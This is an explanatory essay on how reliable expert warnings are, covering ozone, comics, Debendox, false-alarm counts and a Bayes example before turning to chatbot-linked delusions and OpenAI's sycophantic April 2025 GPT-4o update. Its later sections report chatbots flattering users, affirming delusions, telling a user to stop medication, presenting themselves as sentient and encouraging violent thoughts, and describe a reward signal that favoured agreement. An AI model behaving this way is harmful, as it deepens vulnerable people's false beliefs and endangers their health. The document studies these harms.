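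The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

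The benefit so far is harder to measure, because it consists of illnesses prevented. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) credits the phase-out with avoiding hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. IGSD is an advocacy group, and any such figure has to come from a model of a world in which CFC use kept growing. Even if the figure is several times too high, the benefit of heeding the warning far outweighs the loss of CFC spray cans.

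## Warnings that were heeded and wrong, and how common they are

Doctors' warnings have sometimes helped prompt action against harms that later evidence didn't support. American publishers censored their comic books in 1954 after a psychiatrist blamed comics for juvenile delinquency. In 1983 a drug company stopped selling a morning-sickness pill after one of the doctors who had exposed thalidomide said the pill caused birth defects.

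### Comics and juvenile delinquency

Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, treated troubled children, many of whom read comics. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he argued from his own case studies that the "chronic stimulation, temptation and seduction" of comics contributed to many children's problems. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, quotes his argument for acting early. Wertham wrote that when a pest attacks a plant, a good gardener sprays the whole field rather than looking for the cause in that plant alone. This is a fair argument for precaution only if comics do harm children.

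Wertham resembled the experts who had been right about other technologies. He was a doctor, and his opponents had a product to sell. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised his book in the *New York Times*. The book largely inspired a Senate subcommittee's televised hearings on comics in 1954, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*.

The publishers responded by forming a trade association with a strict code on drugs, crime and respect for authority. *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), published by CBLDF, a group that opposes censorship of comics, says the code nearly destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. The industry acted in less than a year, while the American government took nearly half a century to restrict leaded petrol.

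Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, later searched Wertham's papers for letters from librarians. She told Boing Boing (2013) that she was finding inconsistencies by the end of the first day. In 2012 she reported that Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other causes of their troubles. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes her conclusion that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

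Even honest case studies could not have supported Wertham's claim that comics caused delinquency. Most American children read comics at the time, so most delinquents would have read them whether or not comics did any harm. He needed a comparison with well-behaved children, like the one Alice Stewart was about to make between children who had died of cancer and living ones. Tilley discredited his evidence without proving that comics had no effect, but nobody has produced good evidence that they caused delinquency. As Orben points out, adolescent aggression remained a problem after the restrictions. People later blamed it on television and then on video games.

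### McBride's second warning

William McBride, the Sydney obstetrician who had warned about thalidomide in 1961, used some of his award money to set up Foundation 41, a private institute that studied the causes of handicaps in babies. The Independent's *Debendox doctor struck off* reports that he said in 1980 that Debendox, a morning sickness drug called Bendectin in the United States, could cause deformities in a small percentage of embryos. The drug's maker, Merrell Dow, was the successor to the company that had tried to sell thalidomide to Americans.

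To an outsider, the new accusation must have looked much like the old one. In 1982 McBride published an experiment on rabbits that appeared to support the new one, and he testified against Merrell Dow as an expert witness. Families in four countries sued, and the company took the drug off the market in 1983 (Milliken, 1993, *'Thalidomide doctor' guilty of medical fraud*). No regulator had ordered the withdrawal. Merrell Dow maintained that the drug was safe but too expensive to defend in court, so it was responding to the lawsuits at least as much as to McBride.

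One of McBride's research assistants had discovered that McBride had changed some of the figures, and resigned. The dispute became public four years later, when Norman Swan, a paediatrician, accused McBride of fraud in a radio programme. In 1988 an inquiry set up by McBride's own foundation found that he had published statements he knew to be untrue. A state medical tribunal then held hearings that lasted until 1993. It found against him on four of seven allegations about his experiments, cleared him of eight complaints about his work as an obstetrician, and later struck him off.

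McBride admitted altering the data on drug doses and said he regretted it. In private he blamed the drug companies, saying that they had a vested interest in keeping their products on sale and that he had one in "protecting unborn babies".

The fraud didn't prove that Debendox was safe. By 1993, however, the evidence from pregnant women was strongly in the drug's favour, although Milliken wrote that year that there were still scientific arguments on both sides. More than two dozen studies, taken together, had found that birth defects were no more common among babies whose mothers had taken it. Birth defects also didn't become rarer after the drug was withdrawn, even though perhaps a quarter of pregnant American women had taken it at the height of its popularity. Another company went on selling a version in Canada. In 2013 the FDA approved the same two active ingredients again, after American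 women had gone thirty years without an approved drug for morning sickness.

McBride's record was a reason to test Debendox but a poor reason to believe him. Suppose half the doctors who raise alarms are careful and right 60% of the time, while the other half are careless and right 20% of the time. If a doctor chosen at random turns out to be right once, the chance that he is careful rises from 50% to 75%, but the chance that his next warning is right rises only from 40% to 50%.

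The second warning also required a different skill. Thalidomide had deformed so many of the babies exposed to it that an attentive doctor could notice the pattern in his own practice. McBride said Debendox harmed only a small percentage, an effect too small for any single doctor to see reliably. Detecting it takes large studies with a comparison group, and McBride's success in 1961 did not show that he could run one.

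### Counting the false alarms

Two memorable mistakes and four memorable successes are not enough to estimate how often warnings are wrong. Several researchers have tried to count, with very different results.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the chapter on false positives in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Most came from just four works on health scares. They compared each case with the latest scientific reviews, and accepted it as a false positive only if a government had regulated and there was "high confidence" that the suspected risk didn't exist. They sorted the cases as follows:

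| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| No government had regulated | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| A government had regulated a risk that didn't exist | 4 |

The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, which suggests that some of the accusations of false alarm were weak. But the 11 unregulated alarms include Bendectin, because the company withdrew it without being told to, and the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. If all 11 were false alarms, the count would be 15 false against 28 real. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", but they started from a list of disputed cases, not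 from a list of warnings. Their figures therefore show how often claims of a false alarm are wrong, not how common false alarms are among warnings.

The four confirmed mistakes were mostly reasonable at the time. The American government required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists only later found that the mechanism didn't seem to apply to people. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, killing one. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The previous two pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion, so if a vaccine could prevent the entire loss, a 2–3.5% chance of a pandemic was enough to justify the spending.

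The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. It affected one in 100,000–200,000 of those vaccinated but fewer than one in a million other people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute. Vaccinating people at once was defensible given what officials knew, but stockpiling would have made the false alarm much less harmful.

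A book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, examines 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen the cases in the 1970s, so Mazur could judge them with a generation of hindsight. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

The valid warnings usually looked different from the wrong ones at the start. They were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners, and more likely to appear alone than during a run of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. These are only tendencies, and they would have made Rachel Carson's warning about the insecticide DDT seem less likely to be valid, because she was a writer without a research post and the public was already worried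 about other chemicals.

### Warnings that nobody follows up

In medicine, warnings often begin with one doctor describing one patient. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) identified 52 first reports of a suspected side effect in four leading journals from 1963. Five were deliberate studies, and the other 47 were essentially anecdotes. Eighteen years later, Venning considered 35 of the 47 (74%) clearly correct.

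That figure overstates how often later research confirmed a warning, because Venning accepted 28 of the 35 on their original evidence. These reports were convincing when they appeared. Some patients had collapsed immediately after taking the drug. Others had recovered, taken it again and fallen ill again (a positive rechallenge). In other cases, the reaction followed from the drug's known pharmacology. Venning looked for later confirmation only of the remaining 19 reports in the study, and researchers had verified seven of those, or 37%.

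The 12 unverified reports weren't necessarily false. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, that might have been real reactions too uncommon for anyone to report again. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss, that many patients would have had anyway. Even a serious reaction of this kind can take years to confirm. A 1963 report linked the contraceptive pill to a heart attack, but the link took seven years to verify and 13 to become generally accepted.

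More recent surveys suggest that most warnings go unchecked. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes a 2006 survey by Loke's team of 63 suspected reactions that doctors had reported in five journals in 1997. Almost six years after those reports, nobody had examined 52 of the reactions in detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

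The 2024 paper repeats the exercise for safety signals, which suggest a possible new link between a product and a harm and deserve investigation. These signals came from large databases of reported side effects, which researchers search for drugs with an unusually high share of reports about a particular problem, such as miscarriage. An online calculator can make the comparison in seconds, so researchers can easily run hundreds and publish the few that stand out. Loke and colleagues found 56 new signals for 24 drugs. No follow-up study had confirmed any of them, and one study had contradicted one. Other papers had cited the original articles a median of seven times without testing the signals.

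| Sample | Judged right | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| 88 alleged cases of needless regulation | 28 (32%) | 4 false, 32 unsettled, 24 set aside for other reasons |
| 31 public controversies, 1948–1971 | 18 (58%) | 13 false |
| 47 anecdotal drug reports, 1963 | 35 (74%) | 12 unverified |
| The 19 of those that were unconvincing at first | 7 (37%) | 12 unverified |
| 63 drug case reports, 1997 | 3 (5%) | 52 not examined in detail, 8 examined without support from a controlled study |
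| 56 statistical drug signals, 2017–2021 | 0 | 55 with no follow-up study, 1 contradicted |

The percentages differ so much mainly because the surveys sampled different kinds of warnings. Mazur's sample included only warnings that had become national controversies, and by then they had usually attracted some research. A computer can produce a drug signal that nobody ever looks at again. The researchers also used different standards of proof and waited different lengths of time before judging the warnings. A low figure can mean that most warnings were wrong or that nobody checked, and these surveys often don't show which.

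Fears about new media are especially hard to count. Orben begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and cinema crime dramas. Nearly identical fears followed about comics, television, video games and social media. Orben describes a cycle in which the public worries, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can agree, the worry moves to a newer technology.

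Orben's history gives no rate of false alarms, though people sometimes use it to suggest that such fears are always groundless. Its main finding is that research failed to settle the questions. Many of the fears were also too vague to count as early warnings.

No study has measured how often speculative warnings about AI come true. Mazur's sample is the closest in subject because it covers public warnings about technology, but his 58% is probably too high for a warning with no cases or measurements behind it. Venning's 19 unconvincing reports are closer in strength of evidence, though each was based on at least one patient. A warning that a chatbot will harm people's minds also resembles the media fears in Orben's history, so it may stay unresolved for a long time. A reasonable starting estimate seems to be a 10% to 40% chance that a speculative warning is right. The higher end suits a warning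 from a specialist who can point to a well-understood mechanism, although a mechanism found in rats may not operate in people, as with saccharin.

### A worked example

A specialist's warning is evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which it should change someone's mind. Suppose 5% of new technologies carry a particular harm. Specialists warn about 60% of the technologies that carry it and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 technologies:

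| | Specialists warn | Specialists don't warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the harm | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Doesn't carry it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 technologies that specialists warn about, 30 carry the harm, so a warning means a 24% chance. As a formula:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

The result is lower than many people expect, because harmless technologies so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Matthews (2025) gives a similar example from breast screening. The test correctly clears 90% of women without cancer, yet a woman who tests positive has only a 4% chance of having the disease. Senior doctors get this wrong even when they have all the figures.

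Three out of four warnings in the example are wrong, but warnings are still useful. A warning raises the estimated chance of harm from 5% to 24%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 2%. At 24%, a cheap test would usually be worth doing, while an expensive recall usually wouldn't.

A second specialist's warning can add a lot of evidence, but only if the specialist reached the same view independently. In the example, specialists are six times as likely to warn about a harmful technology as about a harmless one, so each independent warning multiplies the odds of harm by six. The odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19 after the first warning, which is a 24% chance, and to 36:19 after the second, which is a 65% chance. If the second specialist is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 24%.

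These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 1% of technologies carried the harm, a technology that drew a warning would have about a 6% chance of carrying it. If instead specialists warned about 30% of harmless technologies rather than 10%, the chance would be about 10%. Studies like Mazur's and Venning's can estimate what percentage of the warnings in their own samples were right, but they can't estimate the inputs, because nobody keeps a list of the technologies that specialists considered and didn't warn about.

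### Scoring a harm that never came

Warnings that people heeded are a problem for all these counts. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. The US government issued similar rules in 1976.

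No such epidemic followed. Perhaps the experiments were never very dangerous, or perhaps the rules prevented an accident. The absence of an epidemic fits both explanations. It is similarly unclear whether the warnings about the year 2000 computer bug were wrong or prevented the harm. In *They Built What?!*, Magid (2024) includes the bug in a history of exaggerated fears about technology and says that most unrepaired computers would only have shown the wrong date. But Magid also allows that the publicity may be why so few were left unrepaired.

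When people heed a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look wrong, which makes specialists seem less reliable than they are. Suppose 20 out of 100 warnings are right, and people heed half of those 20 in time to prevent all the harm. Only ten disasters occur, so anyone who counts disasters will conclude that specialists are right 10% of the time instead of 20%. But counting a warning as correct whenever people heeded it and no disaster followed would be just as misleading, because any of the 80 wrong warnings that people acted on would also look right.

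When heeding a warning prevents the harm that would have confirmed it, evidence from similar products can sometimes be used instead. Venning's survey includes a doctor's 1963 report of liver damage from an antidepressant called phenoxypropazine. The drug was withdrawn from the market, so no later cases could confirm the report. Venning accepted it anyway, because five chemically related drugs had already damaged people's livers.

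It is also easier to judge whether a heeded warning was right if someone somewhere didn't take the precaution, as when West German families took thalidomide while Frances Kelsey was holding it back in the United States. With recombinant DNA, the best evidence came from relaxing the rules, which the US government began to do within a few years. Laboratories then did an enormous number of experiments under much lighter precautions without causing the feared epidemics. The original warning was therefore probably a false alarm for most of those experiments. The evidence is much weaker for the most dangerous work, because the strictest rules stayed in place for it.

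## Chatbots and delusions: a psychiatrist's 2023 prediction

In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or both. OpenAI had released ChatGPT nine months earlier. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

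Østergaard thought chatbots' replies were so realistic that users would feel they were writing to a person while knowing they were not. He argued that this "cognitive dissonance" might fuel delusions in someone already vulnerable. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, also cites his second point, that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia.

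He made up examples of the delusions he expected. One user believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. Another stays up all night with it, works out a way to save the planet and emails the plan to Al Gore. A third finds a secret personal message in the chatbot's choice of words.

There were no verified cases at the time. In 2025, Østergaard described his concern as a "gut feeling" from trying chatbots himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The warning was speculative, based on a possible mechanism and his judgement as a psychiatrist. But he named the harm and the people at risk, so researchers could later check whether he was right.

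### An unanswered editorial

Østergaard wrote for other clinicians and asked them to get to know the technology so they would recognise symptoms connected with it. His article got roughly 100 views a month until the press took an interest in the subject.

No AI company or regulator is known to have responded to the editorial before 2025, though a company may have discussed it privately. Neither Dolan nor Aarhus University mentions a response, and the measures listed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) date from 2025. That August, for example, OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT would respond to people in distress, including referrals to crisis hotlines. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

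An unanswered warning counts as dismissed, but this case differs from that of leaded petrol. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation heard Henderson and Hamilton's arguments and publicly rejected them. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI had read Østergaard's editorial in 2023. Better evidence wouldn't have got the editorial read, though a letter to the company might have.

The absence of known cases in 2023 and 2024 wasn't very reassuring either. An October 2025 opinion article in Psychiatric Times complained that the companies did not carefully monitor or openly report the harm their chatbots did. If that is right, early cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

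### Letters and press reports

After the editorial appeared, Østergaard began to get emails from chatbot users, worried relatives and journalists. They described long sessions in which unusual ideas grew into firm convictions. By mid-2025 newspapers were reporting similar cases. Shortly before, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and critics considered the new version too flattering. Between May and June, monthly views of his article rose to more than 1,300.

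Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, spent up to 16 hours a day on ChatGPT after asking it whether reality was a simulation. It reportedly encouraged him to stop taking his medication and told him he could fly if he fully believed it. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, became convinced he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who reviewed the press cases for a psychiatry podcast, report that ChatGPT told him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. Aarhus University describes two further cases that ended in deaths, both involving men with a history of mental illness.

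The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). These accounts show that delusions like the ones Østergaard had imagined were occurring, but not how common they were, because the people who contact such a group are those who blame a chatbot, and newspapers print the most striking stories. ChatGPT also had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, many of whom would have become psychotic that year even if chatbots were harmless.

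Østergaard agreed that press stories weren't enough. He was "quite certain" that chatbots played a causal part, but called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments.

### The first patients in medical journals

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first case reports of chatbot-related delusions from psychiatric practice. The patient, seen at the University of California, San Francisco, was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. She started using GPT-4o after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

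ChatGPT first told her that it could never replace him. She gave it more details, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces of him online and claimed that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more certain she could reach him, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions went away on antipsychotic medication.

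Her chat log leaves little doubt that ChatGPT encouraged the delusion. But she might have become ill without it, because she had also hardly slept and was taking a prescription stimulant. Three months later, she fell ill again after going back to ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than the positive rechallenges in Venning's drug reports, because she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost more sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate".

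Other case reports have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had stopped sleeping, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness.

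The illness of a Danish student in his twenties is harder to explain by other causes. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs. During eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use in 2025, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians to offer his help, much like the imaginary user who wrote to Al Gore. But he was also under severe stress, with serious illness in his family and a thesis to finish, and some people have a first manic episode without ever using a chatbot.

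### Two searches of hospital records

Case reports start from a patient someone has already noticed, so Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The group reports in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* that the most common problem was worsening or hardening of delusions, but Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that this affected only 11 of the 38. Other patients had suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania.

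The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Of these patients, 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 11 patients with worsened delusions were about 0.02% of those whose records the group searched. The real figure is probably higher, because the search could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. However, the researchers had to judge from brief notes whether the chatbot had done harm, and their leader had proposed the hypothesis they were testing. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show causation. Mentions of harmful use rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

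For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, and divided them into three groups. The "AI psychosis" group had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse. A second group had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and a third had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

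| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | History of psychiatric medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (60.7%) | 16 (57.1%) | 25 (89.3%) |
| Delusions about AI only | 28 | 8 (28.5%) | 22 (78.6%) | 24 (85.7%) |
| Ordinary chatbot use | 17 | 3 (17.6%) | 14 (82.4%) | 16 (94.1%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but doctors may also ask more about recent habits when psychosis first appears. A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean the patient was previously healthy. Since 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode must have had one.

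The researchers also judged the chatbot's role. In 18 of the 28 cases they considered it an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion. They considered the chatbot a catalyst in only three cases, where it set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Two raters agreed on about 83% of these judgements and a third settled the rest, but nobody has validated the categories clinically.

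Of the 28 interactions, 24 appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against that model than it sounds, because the months after its release made up 57% of the study period and chatbots were gaining users throughout.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of those receiving mental health care, or about one in 7,700. That isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the 215,712 used one. If doctors recorded only a tenth of the cases, the true share would be 0.13%. To learn whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, researchers would need a case-control study like Alice Stewart's, with a control group of people who haven't become psychotic, which neither search had.

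### OpenAI's estimate and a test of its chatbot

OpenAI can see many more chatbot conversations than any hospital can. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% measures something different from OpenAI's figures, although they think the two agree. The hospital counted patients whose doctors had noted a harmful interaction at some time in more than three years. OpenAI's software looked for signs of illness, whatever the cause. Suppose 5 in 1,000 users would have a psychotic or manic illness anyway, and one in seven of them revealed it in a given week. OpenAI would then find signs in about 0.07% of users even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. OpenAI's estimate shows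 that very many people in or near a crisis may be talking to ChatGPT, so its replies to them matter.

Elaine Shen and colleagues tested those replies in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which *JAMA Psychiatry* published in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, expressing suspicion, grandiosity or disordered thinking, and 79 neutral messages of similar length and wording. They gave both sets to three versions of ChatGPT. According to PsyPost, a clinician scored each reply as appropriate, somewhat appropriate or inappropriate, and a second clinician checked a random sample.

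*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that, for the free version, the odds of a worse score were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones. The difference in how often bad replies occurred would be smaller. If 5% of neutral messages got a poor reply, for example, 43-fold odds would mean that 69% of psychotic messages did, about 14 times as many. GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, did better than the free one but still gave poorer replies to psychotic messages at nine times the rate for neutral ones.

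Unlike the records searches, this was a controlled experiment. The psychotic content of the messages made the replies worse, and no patient's other problems could explain the difference. But no patients took part, so the experiment can't show that a poor reply makes anyone ill. Each prompt was also a single message, whereas people like Torres and Brooks chatted for days or weeks.

In a later test, researchers simulated a 116-turn conversation with a user who believed the world was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the riskiest responses, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer ones, according to 404 Media. A finding about one model may therefore not apply to its successor. OpenAI had already released at least two more versions of ChatGPT by the time Shen's results appeared.

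### Symptom or cause?

People have worked new technology into their delusions for at least two centuries. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that someone was controlling him with an "air loom" powered by magnetically charged gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern through radio, television and the internet. In one recent group of American patients, 104 of the 201 with delusions had delusions about technology. Radio gave some patients a new explanation for what they were already experiencing, and AI may be doing the same. A patient's claim that an AI is controlling them is therefore poor evidence that AI made them ill. The Vanderbilt researchers were right to count such patients separately.

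Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom of mental illness. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and takes up grand projects, and a chatbot is available all night. Relatives who later find thousands of messages may understandably blame the chatbot for an illness that had already begun. Stewart's critics raised a similar objection, that doctors may have X-rayed women because their pregnancies were already going badly.

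The best reply to both objections is that a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers the user, and the log preserves what it wrote, so researchers don't have to rely on a patient's memory. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship.

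Moore and colleagues used an AI model to label the messages and checked 560 of its labels by hand. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model and the researchers was 0.57, nearly as high as agreement among the researchers (0.61). A bigger limitation is that the team excluded logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Chatbots may have flattered everyone that much at the time. If so, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded and most users didn't, though it could still have harmed the few who were vulnerable.

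*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* formally models how agreement could do harm. Its simulated users revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, but a chatbot biased towards agreeing can still make them certain of something false. A simple calculation illustrates the general idea. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 1% chance of being true, and an adviser is three times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Five independent agreements would raise the chance to 71%. If the adviser agrees with everything, however, the agreements provide no evidence and the chance stays at 1%. The model shows that sycophancy could produce false beliefs in healthy people, but a false belief isn't yet a psychotic illness, and nobody has shown that the patients in the case reports became ill this way.

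### How much of the prediction has come true

Østergaard was right that AI-associated delusions would appear, and some of them closely resemble his invented examples. Chatbots also seem likely to worsen delusions in some people who already have them or are developing them. Clinicians in several countries have described this happening. Chatbots encouraged delusions in the logs and gave similar replies in controlled tests. *The Parallel Consultation* is more cautious and concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis. That is strictly correct, because no study has measured how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. But a person who is starting to lose touch with reality usually needs someone to question their beliefs, and the chatbots in the logs reinforced those beliefs instead, which probably harms some people.

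There is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. It consists mainly of a few case reports, press stories such as Brooks's, and three Vanderbilt patients for whom the researchers considered a chatbot the catalyst. The editorial's prediction was only about people prone to psychosis. That makes it easier to defend but harder to test, because almost anyone who becomes psychotic can look prone to it afterwards. The UCSF patient, for example, had no earlier psychosis but described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking".

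The mechanism Østergaard proposed in 2023 has less support than his prediction. According to Dolan, the editorial mentioned chatbots that confirm far-fetched ideas but focused on how strange it is to talk to a machine that seems human. Østergaard put much more weight on sycophancy in 2025, after OpenAI and others had drawn attention to it. Most of the later evidence is also about sycophancy, and none of these studies tests whether cognitive dissonance plays any part. Frances Kelsey was also right to worry about thalidomide in pregnancy without foreseeing what the drug would do.

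Nobody knows how common the harm is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 papers, but only seven were about AI psychosis, and six of those were conceptual. The records searches also don't show whether psychosis has become more common since 2022. Psychosis was common long before chatbots, so even several thousand extra cases a year could be hard to see in national figures. Widukind Lenz, by contrast, could point to a malformation that doctors had hardly seen before thalidomide.

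## OpenAI's expert testers and advisers, 2025–2026

Søren Østergaard published his warning in a psychiatry journal, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read it in 2023. Experts who work for a company or sit on one of its panels can warn it much more easily. Yet in 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that some of its testers had doubts about, and it later went ahead with a feature that its advisers reportedly opposed. In September 2026 it canceled a model after its researchers raised concerns, but within days it had also dismissed three safety researchers.

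### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. In another, it insisted after an hour of conversation that the user was "a divine messenger from God".

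The problem came from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. This and other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

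Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
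| A/B test | Whether a small number of users liked the new version | They did |

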